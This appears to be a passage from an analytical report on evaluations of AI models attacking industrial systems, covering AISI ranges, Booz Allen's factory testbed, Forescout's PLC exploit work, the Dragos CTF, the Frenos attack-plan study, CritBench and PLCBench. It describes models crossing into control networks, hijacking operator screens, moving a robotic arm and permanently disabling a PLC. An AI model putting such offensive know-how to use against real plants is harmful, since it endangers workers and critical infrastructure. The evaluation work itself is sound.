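The token limit probably makes the score too low. AISI allowed each run up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and found that Mythos Preview was still improving on AISI's ranges at that limit. A run of that size cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, so a well-funded attacker could afford far more. A higher limit could raise both r and q, because a model that uses most of its tokens on the IT sections has few left for the controller.

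The model also worked alone. In its report on Zero Energy, AISI acknowledged that a person steering the agent could improve its results and that it had not measured how much a model could help a human attacker. This matters for Cooling Tower too, because a person who knew the plant might supply the engineering knowledge that the model lacked. AISI also warned, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, that its controlled tests don't necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get a public model to do.

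## Laboratory attacks on real industrial equipment by Booz Allen and Forescout

AISI's results don't show whether Cooling Tower's last steps involve a physical process. But in a test that the American consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton published on 6 October 2026, the models attacked real machines, and one model moved a robotic arm.

### The Booz Allen test

Booz Allen ran the test in an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, on equipment that stood in for a factory. According to Help Net Security, the setup had hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, sensors, a motor drive, the arm and a SCADA platform, which is software that operators use to monitor and control a plant. The network had separate office and production zones with a buffer between them.

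Booz Allen used two leading models and declined to name them, according to a report in The Register cited by the Greek technology publication Infocom. Its staff told the models which parts of the network they could attack, but gave them no source code, engineering documents or advice on industrial systems. Help Net Security says the models got "nothing else", but Infocom says they also got general directions. Even a hint such as "look for a robot" would have saved a model some of the work.

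A person had to approve every exploit and every action that could have a physical effect. The models met all eight of Booz Allen's objectives. In one run, a model moved from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes this run as starting from a perimeter compromise, so the 16 minutes probably leave out most of the work of breaking in from outside. It's unclear whether they include time spent waiting for approval.

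Some of the models' actions failed. One model tried to take over the operators' screens but edited the wrong version of the display, which had no effect. It then found the version in use and filled the screens with its own content. A controller at first rejected a stop command, and on one run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. Firewalls and other security software slowed or blocked some actions, but the models often found another way.

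### Sorting the results by skill

News coverage of the laboratory test describes what the models did but doesn't list the eight objectives. The conveyor-belt test can still be applied to the reported actions.

| Reported action | Main skill | Would a different process change the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping the network and matching devices to known weaknesses | Intrusion | No |
| Writing exploits and moving into the control zone | Intrusion | No |
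| Taking over the operators' screens | Intrusion | No, although believable false readings would depend on the process |
| Finding a gateway already logged in to 14 devices | Intrusion | No |
| Commanding a controller to stop or a motor to start | Intrusion | No, although the consequences would differ |
| Recognising a protective relay as safety-critical | General engineering knowledge | Partly |
| Taking control of the robotic arm and moving it | Mostly intrusion | Partly, because the arm has its own limits of movement |

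Nearly everything in the table consists of accessing devices or sending them commands. None of the reported actions required a model to predict how a temperature or pressure would change over time, or to know how a piece of equipment fails.

The gateway result comes closest to a serious attack on a process. From that one machine, a model could have sent commands to every PLC it had identified, and it observed that it could also "make the operator screens lie." An attacker who could do both might disturb a process while the operators saw nothing wrong. But Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that the model inferred this ability and didn't deceive a real operator with false measurements. The model instead covered the whole screen, which any operator would notice. To fool the staff, it would have had to produce readings that looked normal for that plant and stayed consistent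 with one another, which takes process knowledge.

### The protective relay

The best evidence of engineering judgement concerns a protective relay, a device that trips circuit breakers when it detects an electrical fault. A model found that the relay kept trying to contact another device that didn't answer. It flagged the relay as safety-critical and worked out how it might impersonate the missing device, which could have let it listen in and, under the right conditions, take control.

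Recognising the relay's importance took some knowledge of electrical equipment, though no more than an introductory textbook contains. Someone who knew only about networks might have ignored the relay or treated it as another badly configured machine. According to Infocom, Booz Allen had also instructed the models to point out risks to safety-critical equipment, so the model was already looking for such devices. The impersonation itself counts as network intrusion, because it depends on how the relay communicates and would work whatever the circuit was connected to.

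The model identified this relay as important, which is a reasonable start, but most of the engineering comes after that. An engineer would next ask what the relay protected, which faults it could detect, and how long the equipment behind it could survive without it. Neither Help Net Security nor Infocom reports that the model investigated any of these questions.

### Moving an arm and harming a process

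A robot's controller handles most of the engineering needed to move its arm. A programmer specifies a position, and the controller calculates how far each joint should turn and keeps the motors on course. Someone with administrator rights can therefore move the arm without knowing how heavy it is.

Infocom adds that the agent mapped the arm's protection zones and limits of movement. Finding these safety margins is partly process engineering, but robot controllers commonly store such limits as settings, and an agent with administrator rights may have just read them. An agent could learn from the settings where the engineers wanted the arm to stop, but little about what would break if it went further.

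In the heated tank from earlier, the equivalent of moving the arm is switching on the heater. The water temperature T responds much more slowly. Ignoring heat losses,

dT/dt = u/C

where u is the heater's power and C is the heat needed to warm the tank by one degree, about 4,200 kilojoules. At 20 kilowatts, one degree takes about three and a half minutes, and 30 degrees takes about an hour and three quarters. The tank's controls would probably end the attempt long before that. An evaluator who recorded only that the heater came on would report a success within the first second. Zhou and colleagues' requirement of a sustained physical effect is much stricter.

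This comparison slightly understates the significance of the Booz Allen test, because factory machinery can do harm as soon as it moves. A swinging robot could injure someone standing next to it, and the attacker wouldn't need to know any chemistry. The test is therefore more worrying for factories with moving machinery than for plants where an attacker would have to push a process past its limits and hold it there. Booz Allen called the results preliminary, according to Infocom, and the consequences at a real plant would depend on its equipment and engineering safeguards.

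### Forescout's controller exploit

The security company Forescout tested a narrower skill in 2026. Its researchers already had an exploit that let them run their own code on one model of PLC without a password, and they tested whether Claude could adapt it to a similar PLC from the same manufacturer. Claude had the original exploit, a copy of the second PLC's firmware, standard analysis tools and a real PLC to test on. It had no source code and no way to inspect the device's internal state while it was running.

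The researchers began with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which found a different flaw from the one they had in mind, possibly one nobody had reported before. In a later session, Claude misread the software and produced an exploit that didn't work, but its notes helped in the next session. Claude then crashed the PLC, which confirmed that the flaw existed.

Getting from a crash to control took much longer. Claude followed false leads and analysed irrelevant code, and several sessions reached the limit on how much text the model could consider at once. The researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6, which had a higher limit, pointed it to the right part of the software, and worked through some of the code with it.

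This eventually succeeded. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes of session time, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model use, or about $63 an hour. Once Claude could reliably run code on the device, it took only 12 minutes to produce two harmless programs that made the PLC send messages over the network. The researchers then asked for a more capable remote-control program, and one of Claude's attempts permanently disabled the PLC.

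All of this work would have been the same whatever the PLC controlled, so the experiment tested intrusion. It also showed that an attack can cause lasting damage without any process engineering. Claude ruined the PLC by mistake, and the researchers lost the controller they were trying to take over.

Forescout's researchers didn't ask Claude to repeat one part of their earlier work, in which they had shown how the original exploit could help an attacker defeat the safeguards on a movable bridge. They wrote that this part had taken a great deal of expertise and effort.

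### How much weight the two tests can bear

"All eight objectives met" could mean that the models met each objective at least once in several attempts, which doesn't require near-perfect reliability. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt, given ten attempts at each objective, would meet all eight about 80% of the time. Booz Allen also chose the objectives and built the factory, and as Eurasia Review notes, only independent replication would show how broadly the results apply. Booz Allen's models made substantial progress using default passwords, whereas none of the passwords Claude tried in Monterrey worked, so the testbed may have been easier to attack than some real plants.

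Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index, a ranking based on office networks and software flaws, is more informative than its factory test. For the index, the firm names the models, repeats the runs, and checks the results against network and security logs. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* adds that the firm gave the models no supporting software (a scaffold), so that it could measure what each could do alone. Without similar details for the factory test, outsiders cannot tell how much the scaffold contributed.

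The missing names also matter because an ordinary customer might not get the same help from the same models if the factory test used special access. Booz Allen found that every American frontier developer in its ranking now restricts autonomous attacks, and some models refused when the firm lacked privileged access.

Both companies also have a commercial interest in the threat they describe. Booz Allen's *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 industrial security assessments, and ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* reports that the firm launched a product for misleading AI attackers alongside its September report on the threat from them. The firm has also been a partner of OpenAI since June, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Hamilton, OpenAI Team Up to Accelerate Secure AI*. This is a concern because readers don't know whose models it tested. Forescout ends its report by recommending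 closer monitoring of OT and promoting its own defence framework. But it also published the cost, the false leads and the broken PLC, none of which makes the threat look greater, so its account of the experiment is fairly credible.

### Speed and expertise

Differences in the tasks and models explain the gap between 16 minutes and more than eight hours. Booz Allen's models mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords, while Forescout set Claude a hard software problem that most attackers would avoid. Forescout also used older models. Claude Opus 5, which led Booz Allen's ranking in October, is newer than Opus 4.6, so the Forescout experiment is a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

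One fast run shows that a model can cross a factory network in about a quarter of an hour, at least when a person approves its actions promptly, so defenders can't count on an intruder needing days. Help Net Security says the same work used to take several specialists days, which is plausible, but nobody timed a human team on Booz Allen's testbed. A faster intrusion also doesn't speed up the physical process. The tank's operators would still have time to respond, while the operators of a robotic arm might have none.

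Booz Allen's staff gave the models no OT guidance, so the knowledge of industrial protocols and operator software came from the models. This is good evidence that an attacker now needs less specialist knowledge to reach industrial devices and send them commands. Neither company compared similar people working with and without a model, so the results don't measure uplift, which is how much a model's help improves a person's performance.

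Forescout conceded that without Claude, its researcher might have finished faster, spent less and kept the PLC working. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* notes that $500 is a trivial sum for a government, but a bigger budget wouldn't have replaced the expert. Cybersecurity Dive reports that significant hurdles remain before anyone could repeat the attack without human guidance. Forescout expects AI to make it cheaper to adapt an exploit to many related devices, but one adaptation isn't enough to estimate how quickly the cost would fall. Its researchers could tell when Claude was on the wrong track partly because they had already solved the same problem on another PLC. A beginner would have had to judge Claude's work from only its explanations and the PLC's repeated crashes.

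## Industrial capture-the-flag contests and written attack plans

The Booz Allen and Forescout tests needed real controllers, which cost money and, as Forescout found, can break. It is cheaper to give a model files to analyse or ask it to write a plan for attacking a plant. An AI agent did well in an industrial security contest based on analysing files in 2025, and several models did well at writing attack plans in 2026. Neither test included a running physical process that an attack could disrupt or damage.

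### An AI agent in the Dragos contest

Dragos, the company that investigated the Monterrey intrusion, ran a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest on industrial security from 29 to 31 October 2025. More than 1,000 teams had 48 hours to solve 34 puzzles worth 20,500 points in total. One entrant was CAI (Cybersecurity AI), an open-source agent built by the Spanish company Alias Robotics and powered mainly by the model alias1.

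*Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that CAI solved 32 of the 34 puzzles and finished sixth with 18,900 points. The table compares CAI's score over time with the winning team's.

| Hours into the contest | CAI | Eventual winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 2,900 | 7,300 |
| 7 | 11,700 | 8,700 |
| 10 | 15,100 | 15,900 |
| 24 | 18,900 | 18,900 |
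| 48 | 18,900 | 19,900 |

CAI started slowly, partly because a person had to fetch each puzzle and submit each answer, and the early puzzles were short. It ranked first between the seventh and eighth hours and solved its last puzzle after about 20 hours. Its developers paused it at hour 24 and did not restart it.

The developers emphasise that CAI reached 10,000 points 37% faster than the average of the top five human teams. One of those teams took more than 20 hours, which lowers the average speed. The fastest human team reached 10,000 points about ten minutes after CAI.

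CAI stalled on two puzzles. No team solved one of them, and only the top three solved the other, a 1,000-point hardware puzzle called "Moot Force". With some human help, CAI tried to guess the answer by brute force and to infer it from response times, but both methods failed. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues partly blame the early stop for CAI's sixth place, but by then only one puzzle remained that any team managed to solve, so the extra 24 hours would have helped only if CAI had solved it. They also suggest that the last puzzles needed specialised domain knowledge or creative insight. CAI probably didn't fail for lack of process-engineering knowledge, because the methods it tried are ways of extracting a secret from a device or program.

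Alias Robotics' *Case Studies* presents the result as proof that AI-driven security testing is viable for critical infrastructure. All its authors work at the company, which sells security services based on CAI. The scores come from the official leaderboard, so they are fairly trustworthy, although the 18,900 leaves out the points CAI lost by taking every available hint. The amount of human help, which the developers describe as minimal, is harder to check. They also mention occasionally using other companies' models alongside their own.

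### What the puzzles tested

The paper breaks the score down by puzzle type, so readers can sort the puzzles by skill. A packet capture is a recording of network traffic, and reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code.

| Type of puzzle | Points available | CAI's points | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensics | 5,800 | 5,800 | Reconstructing a break-in |
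| Industrial packet captures | 3,200 | 3,200 | Reading industrial protocols |
| Reverse engineering with packet captures | 3,600 | 3,000 | Analysing software and protocols |
| Industrial hardware | 3,600 | 2,600 | Analysing devices |
| Binary analysis, including malware | 1,800 | 1,800 | Analysing software |
| Windows event logs | 1,200 | 1,200 | Reconstructing a break-in |
| Trivia, phishing and an introduction | 1,300 | 1,300 | General security knowledge |

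None of these types is about a physical process. Roughly 45% of the points came from forensics, binary analysis, Windows logs and other puzzles that would fit an ordinary office-security contest. About half came from puzzles involving industrial protocols or devices, but most of those count as intrusion under the conveyor-belt test, because a protocol carries a number the same way whether it is a water temperature or a belt speed.

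Some puzzles may still have required some knowledge of a plant, but the one that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues work through in detail did not. It was a 400-point puzzle about a suspicious Windows program, with hints that the answer was simple. CAI listed the readable text inside the file and found the answer there. This took under seven minutes, including the time a person needed to submit the answer.

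The contest is also limited as a test of intrusion. Most of the points were for investigating attacks, which is defenders' work. The skills overlap, since someone who can analyse malware is better prepared to write it, but analysing a recording of a break-in doesn't require getting into a network or staying there unnoticed. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that a CTF puzzle has a well-defined goal and a solution known to exist. They also cite their earlier benchmark, CAIBench, in which models succeeded on about 70% of knowledge questions but only 20% to 40% of multi-step tasks with an adversary.

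As evidence that CAI works outside a contest, its developers cite a separate assessment of a commercial heat pump. The agent recovered exposed passwords and, according to the developers, could have changed the heating settings remotely. This intrusion on a real product is worrying because the weaknesses were still there more than 120 days after the first report to the manufacturer. But as with the heated tank, being able to change a setting doesn't establish what the change would do.

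CAI scored 92% of the available points a year ago with a model that is now old. The best current models would probably score close to 100%, so evaluators could no longer use the same puzzles to compare strong models.

A model can also score low because it refuses to do the work. When the developers tried some of the puzzles with Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it repeatedly refused to analyse malware even after they explained that this was a contest. A grader who recorded only solved puzzles would have counted those refusals as a lack of skill.

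### The Frenos study of attack plans

In October 2026, the security company Frenos published a study of how well AI models plan attacks on industrial systems such as water treatment. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that the study covered ten models, which Frenos did not name. According to Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, six were frontier models and four were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two of the open-weight models were American and two were foreign.

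Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* breaks the study's 16,980 tests down into 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs. Only about 15% of the tests asked for a complete plan.

In those attempts, Frenos told the model about the target, the attacker's existing access, the available actions and the objective, and the model had to arrange the actions into a sequence. Frenos counted the plan as a success if the sequence would have reached the objective in a simulation.

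The three best models succeeded in 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% of attempts, and the other three frontier models in 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9%. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2%, more than any of those three, and the best American open-weight model in 5.2%. Key4biz's fuller list shows that the scores from 17.9% to 31.9% belong to the three weaker frontier models. Yeniçağ, a Turkish newspaper, describes that range as "full success" rates, which could make it look like a stricter score for the leading models.

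Each model made 252 attempts on average. At a success rate of 90%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, or somewhat more because the models attempted the same attack paths repeatedly. The gap between the leading three and the rest is much too large to be luck, but its cause is unclear. Some of the weaker models may have refused, as Claude Code did in the Dragos contest. The open-weight models mostly did worse than the commercial ones. Yeni Şafak attributes this gap to differences in safeguards, but looser safeguards should have helped the open-weight models.

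Frenos also distinguished coverage, the share of attack paths on which a model succeeded at least once, from consistency, the share of all attempts that succeeded. The two can differ a great deal. If a model had an independent 18% chance on every attempt, ten attempts at each path would give it

1 − 0.82¹⁰ ≈ 0.86

or 86% coverage. But an attacker with ten plans and no simulator wouldn't know which of them worked. The published percentages are shares of attempts, so they measure consistency, which is the more useful figure for someone who can try only once.

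The 576 simulated runs are the least clear part of the study. Sabin, Key4biz and Yeni Şafak don't report what happened in them. Testing one plan per run would have covered at most 23% of the 2,520 plans, so Frenos must have tested many plans in a single run or scored most of them in some other way, perhaps with a quicker check in the same simulator. Until it's clear how the runs relate to the plans, the runs don't strengthen the 90% figure.

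### What a simulator of attack paths can check

Frenos sells simulated attacks and advertises a "cyber digital twin" built from a customer's network configuration and security data (Frenos, 2026). The twin models the network, not the plant's machinery. Frenos claims to run hundreds of millions of simulations per second, a speed that suits checks on a network map far better than calculations of pressure and temperature.

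In an announcement about the catalogue of attacker actions behind its product, Frenos (2026) explains that it models each action with the conditions required to carry it out and the possible outcomes. Neither announcement concerns the study, which may have used a different simulator. But if it worked in a similar way, checking a plan would be a matter of logic. Let S₀ be the set of things that are true at the start, such as the attacker's existing access. Each action aₖ must satisfy

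conditions(aₖ) ⊆ Sₖ₋₁, and then Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ ∪ outcomes(aₖ)

Everything an action requires must be true before it is carried out, and its outcomes then become available to later actions. The plan succeeds if the objective is in the final set.

For the heated tank, the objective might be "the attacker can change the target temperature". A plan that gets the attacker into the PLC with the right permissions would pass. The calculation doesn't include the water or the thermostat, so a plan can pass without accounting for the thermostat cutting the power.

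The mistakes Frenos found are consistent with this. Models sometimes skipped necessary steps or assumed privileges they didn't have, so the conditions for an action weren't met. Assuming privileges is an error about access, and skipping steps may be too. None of the reported mistakes involved misjudging how a process would respond, more likely because the test could not detect such mistakes than because the models were good at process engineering.

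### Why a plausible plan is weak evidence

A physical-sounding objective wouldn't fix this by itself. If Frenos had asked for lasting damage, and the list of available actions had included one that the simulator treated as causing damage, the researchers would have done the engineering when they wrote the list. The model would only have had to find a way to that action. Frenos also supplied the information about the target, which Green and colleagues' attacker would have had to piece together.

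A written plan can also contain physical errors that nobody notices. "Set the heater to full power and wait for the tank to overheat" sounds plausible, but the tank's PLC would overwrite the command. An engineer might spot the mistake, but a reader without that training might well mark the step as correct, especially if the rest of the plan was good.

The lack of feedback can also make a model look worse than it is. In Booz Allen's live test, the model that edited the wrong operator screen could see its mistake and correct it, which a model that writes a plan in one go can't do. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that the study used a relatively simple setup and that a more capable one might have given the models a bigger advantage. This is plausible, though Frenos didn't measure it.

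The 90% figure is still decent evidence that some models can put the steps of a network attack in a workable order when given the facts. Key4biz points out that a competent supervisor could catch the models' errors, so the plans may be most useful to people who already know a lot. Frenos also warned that freely available models would soon make such attacks easier, but a single round of tests can't show how fast those models are improving. The company has an interest in the warning, since in May it began offering free assessments of readiness for "Mythos-class" threats to promote its paid product.

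### A puzzle that would need process engineering

Puzzles can include the physical process. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recommend that future evaluations simulate consequences, including failures that spread from one part of a plant to another. In a simpler puzzle, the solver could use recorded plant data to find a faulty sensor, which is ordinary work for a process engineer and doesn't teach attack methods.

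The heated tank would do for a small example. The solver gets a log of one hour in which the heater ran at 10 kilowatts and nobody drew any water. One temperature sensor rose by 8.3 degrees and another by 5.1. Anyone can see that the sensors disagree, but finding the faulty one takes some physics. The heater delivered 36,000 kilojoules, and the tank needs about 4,200 kilojoules per degree, so without losses the water should have warmed by

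ΔT = 36,000 / 4,200 ≈ 8.6 degrees

The first sensor's reading fits, allowing for a little heat lost through the walls. The second would be right only if the tank had lost about 40% of its heat within the hour, which a decently insulated tank wouldn't do, so the second sensor is almost certainly faulty.

With only two sensors, a model could guess correctly half the time. A full puzzle would have dozens, and the model would also have to report when the fault began and how large it was. The fault should be a slow drift, because a sensor stuck at one value is easy to see in a plot of the data. The evaluator could also give some models the same log with the units, labels and plant description removed. If they found the fault just as often, the puzzle would be testing a general ability to spot odd patterns. If they did much worse, success with the full log probably depends on knowledge of the process.

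This puzzle counts as engineering under the conveyor-belt test because its heat calculation would be useless on a belt. But it covers only part of the skill, since a solver can find a bad sensor without knowing how equipment fails or how close it is to its limits. Separate tests of engineering knowledge can cover those topics directly. A recorded log also doesn't change in response to the solver's actions, so an evaluator needs a running process, real or simulated, to test whether a model can bring it to a chosen state and keep it there.

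## CritBench: knowledge and live control of electrical substations

Electrical substations are one setting where researchers have tested models on running devices as well as on files. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five language models on 81 tasks, some requiring only reading and others requiring action. The researchers, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, ran the tasks with and without purpose-built software tools, which helps show how much of a score comes from the model itself.

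### What a digital substation does

A substation is a junction in the power grid. Its transformers change the voltage, and its circuit breakers connect and disconnect lines. Protective relays, like the one in the Booz Allen laboratory, trip the breakers.

In an older substation, separate copper wires carry measurements and commands. In a digital substation, devices near the equipment digitize measurements and send them over a network. Small computers called intelligent electronic devices (IEDs) use this data to protect and control the equipment. An international standard, IEC 61850, defines the messages these devices exchange and the format of the files that describe the substation.

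Keppler and colleagues expected this setting to be hard for language models. A web server usually returns an error message that explains what went wrong, while an industrial device may return unfamiliar binary data or nothing at all. Models' training data also contains far more text about websites than about substations.

### The tasks and the scoring

Thirty of the tasks use configuration files from real hardware. A model might have to count the protection functions in a relay or find equipment that someone added without documenting it. Another 30 tasks use recorded network traffic, and some require matching a device in one recording to the same device in another. In the last 21 tasks, the model works with simulated IEDs that run real protocol software. It may have to list what a device offers or change the device's state, for example by opening a breaker.

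A program scores every task with fixed checks. It compares written answers with the correct ones and checks changes to a device by reading the device's state through a separate channel. If the task is to open a breaker, a convincing explanation earns little credit unless the breaker is open. Some tasks give partial credit.

The example instructions for the live tasks state that the model already has permission to read from and write to the device. These tasks skip the kind of login page that stopped the Monterrey intruder, so the only intrusion skill they measure is communicating with controllers.

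### Results by type of task

Each table cell shows the score without the special tools, then the score with them. Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5 are open-weight models.

| Model | Configuration files | Recorded traffic | Live devices | All 81 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.7% → 94.7% | 85.0% → 93.3% | 60.1% → 98.1% | 82.5% → 95.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80.5% → 96.9% | 90.0% → 86.7% | 25.5% → 82.4% | 69.8% → 89.4% |
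| MiniMax M2.5 | 86.4% → 97.4% | 75.0% → 86.7% | 31.2% → 82.6% | 67.9% → 89.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.3% → 96.1% | 76.7% → 83.3% | 48.3% → 76.6% | 69.9% → 86.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 46.7% → 79.1% | 23.3% → 33.3% | 39.9% → 57.2% | 36.3% → 56.5% |

Without the tools, every model did worse on live devices than on configuration files. GPT-5.1 scored about 36 percentage points lower, and the two open-weight models about 55 points lower. There were only 21 live tasks, so each is worth nearly 5 points, but a 36-point gap is still too large to plausibly be luck.

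Keppler and colleagues also give an overall accuracy of 86.4% for GPT-5.1, which matches neither of the model's totals in the table. They seem to have pooled runs with and without tools, so the figure probably describes neither setup. For all five models, the overall figure is about a third of the way from the lower total to the higher one, as it would be if two of every three runs had no tools.

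If that is right, the scores with tools come from a single run of each task. Even a perfect score on 21 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of about 84%, so GPT-5.1's 98.1% doesn't show that it was almost perfectly reliable.

### What the tools supplied

The tools, called CritLayer, are ready-made functions for the protocols that substations use. A model calls a function and gets back an organised result. Without CritLayer, the models worked almost entirely through a general-purpose command line and often had to guess at commands.

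Keppler and colleagues report that success over all runs rose from 58.1% without the tools to 77.8% with them. Simple averages of the totals in the table are higher, at 65.3% and 83.4%, presumably because the mix of runs is different, but the gain is similar. More than half of that gain comes from the live tasks, although they make up only a quarter of the benchmark. The average live score nearly doubled, from 41% to 79%, while scores on recorded traffic rose by only about 7 points.

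The tools recovered about 95% of the points GPT-5.1 had lost on live devices, the largest share for any model. GPT-5.1 evidently had the knowledge it needed but lacked a dependable way to communicate with the devices. For GPT-5 nano, the tools recovered only about 29% of the lost points, so its weakness went well beyond missing software.

The tools also changed how the models ranked on live devices. Without them, the open-weight models Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5 scored below GPT-5 nano. When all the models had suitable tools, both finished about 25 points ahead of GPT-5 nano and also beat GPT-5 mini. Testing only without the tools would have made the two open-weight models look the least capable of controlling a substation device.

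A low score on live equipment can therefore mean that the evaluator didn't supply the right software. People who know substation protocols well built CritLayer, so a high score with it partly reflects intrusion skill supplied by the scaffold. An attacker could get that part from a programmer or from published software, and CritBench itself is open source, so the score without tools is a poor guide to what a model could do for a determined user.

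The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes Stormbreaker, a testbed for power systems in which evaluators can vary the instructions, tools or environment and measure the effect of each change. They can also make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. The announcement includes no results, but the approach fits CritBench's findings, where changing the tools moved GPT-5.1's live score by 38 points.

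### Was it a gap between knowing and doing?

Keppler and colleagues interpret their results as showing a gap between conceptual knowledge and reliable autonomy. They found that models could explore a live device but struggled to change it, often because they tried to write to read-only values. This interpretation fits the scores without tools, but it fits GPT-5.1's scores with tools poorly, since that model did slightly better on live devices than on files when it had tools. The other four models still scored roughly 15 to 22 points lower on live devices.

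Some of the gap between file tasks and live-device tasks may come from difficulty alone, because the live tasks that change a device are among the hardest in the benchmark. A cleaner comparison would have models retrieve the same fact from a file and from a running device. The tool experiment doesn't have this weakness, because it repeats the same tasks.

The paper's appendix outlines ten of the 21 live tasks, and about half of those ask the model only to collect information. If the rest are similar, a model that could read from devices but not change them would score around 50%. GPT-5.1 scored 60.1% without tools, so its success rate at actual control might be much lower. Separate scores for the two kinds of live task would show whether it is.

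The tasks also mostly test knowledge of a standard. To count the overcurrent functions in a relay's file, a model has to recognise their abbreviation, but it doesn't have to know how much current a transformer can carry or for how long. Some of the example instructions even explain the standard's categories. The conveyor-belt test doesn't fit well here, because substation protocols aren't used to run conveyor belts, but a similar test works. Moving the same relay to a line with twice the load wouldn't change the correct count.

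Questions about the power system itself appear to be harder. EPRI (2025), a non-profit energy research organisation, found that leading models scored 83–86% on its multiple-choice questions, while the top models scored 46–71% on expert-level questions without answer options. Those questions cover many parts of a utility's work, so they don't directly measure the knowledge an attacker would need either.

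### Newer models

All five models are now old, and nobody appears to have published CritBench results for their successors. GPT-5.1 already scored 95.1% with the tools, which leaves little room to measure improvement. A new run without the tools would be more useful because it would show whether current models can make up for the missing software.

Models can probably build their own tools for communicating with substation devices, at least to some extent. Help Net Security reports that the two Astra models built or repaired their own tools in AISI's Zero Energy range. That range was a corporate network, so the evidence for substations is indirect, but writing a program to communicate with an unfamiliar device is a similar task. Booz Allen's unnamed models also controlled real industrial devices without OT guidance.

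Newer models can also work on a problem for much longer. GPT-5.1's median run in CritBench took 25 seconds, used 17,400 tokens and cost three cents. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens, about 4,000 times as many. The tasks differ greatly in size, and a short run may just mean that the task was easy. But a model that can't find the right command in half a minute might find it, or write a replacement, in an hour.

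A rerun could still produce misleadingly low scores if the models refused, as Claude Code did with puzzles from the Dragos contest. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested recent models on Cybench, a set of ordinary IT security puzzles. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1%, while Claude Fable 5 scored zero because it refused all 117 attempts before using any tools. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 90.6% of the time and scored 9.4%, so it must have solved every puzzle it didn't refuse.

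### What happens after the breaker opens

CritBench checks only the state of a device. It doesn't model how electricity divides among the lines of a grid (power flow), so it can't show whether a changed device affects anyone's electricity.

Suppose two identical lines supply a town, and each can carry 100 megawatts. If the town uses 80 megawatts, each line carries 40. When a breaker disconnects one line, the other carries all 80. Operators would want the line back, but customers wouldn't notice. If the town uses 120 megawatts, the remaining line is 20% over its limit, and operators have to reduce demand or restore the other line. CritBench would give both cases the same score because the breaker is open in each.

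Some changes would have no immediate effect. A relay with a wrong protection setting behaves normally until a fault occurs, but the check would record success as soon as the setting changed. Zhou and colleagues found the equivalent problem on PLCs, where an accepted write may not affect the process. Operators can normally close an open breaker again, so opening one causes disruption at most. Keppler and colleagues mention that substation attacks could wreck high-voltage transformers, but none of their tasks tests whether a model could cause such damage.

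Simulations that could fill this gap already exist. Tossa, Madrigal and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Stepped Cyber-Physical Simulation of DoS, DoD, and FDI Attacks*, simulated a day on a small standard test grid and solved the power-flow equations at each time step. Their program records the true and measured voltages, the output of each generator, the losses and any voltage outside its limits. If an evaluator connected CritBench's breakers to a simulation like this, the score could depend on what happened to the simulated grid. In a related analysis, *LLM-Guided Cyber-Physical Attack Path Identification in Smart Grids* (2026) compares attack paths that language models identify with the results of cascading-failure simulations.

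Real hardware would add details that software leaves out, such as the quirks of each manufacturer's relays. NLR, a US national laboratory, has a cyber range that connects simulated power systems to physical equipment. Keppler and colleagues plan to move some of their tasks to hardware-in-the-loop tests, partly to capture how the devices interact with a physical process. KIT may already have the equipment they need. Its *GenAI Cybersecurity for Energy Systems* describes a laboratory at the institute with substations built from several manufacturers' devices.

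## PLCBench: from controller access to a sustained physical effect

CritBench checks whether a breaker is open, but not what that does to the grid. PLCBench, which Zhou and colleagues released in August 2026, follows an attack through to the physical process. It uses real PLCs and simulated processes, and a run succeeds only if the process stays in a chosen abnormal state for 30 seconds. The benchmark also records how far each failed run got, so it can distinguish a model that couldn't use the PLC from one that could but didn't get the process to the target.

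### How a run works

PLCBench uses four commercial PLCs, from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, and four simulated processes. The simplest process is a single tank whose water level the PLC keeps steady. The second is a heated process with PID feedback and a protective trip. In the third, level and temperature affect each other, and the fourth has four linked tanks fed by two pumps. Each PLC ran each process, giving 16 pairings. Five models tried each pairing three times, for 240 runs.

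Each run begins after the break-in, when the agent can already reach the PLC over the network. The agent knows the PLC's address, the type of process it controls and the target state, and it can request a limited set of process readings. It doesn't know which protocol the PLC uses, where the PLC stores each value, what the control program does, or how to reach the target state. It can write and run its own programs using public software libraries, and it has 100 actions or one hour, whichever runs out first. The rules forbid stopping or reprogramming the PLC, so the agent has to work by reading and writing values while the control program keeps running.

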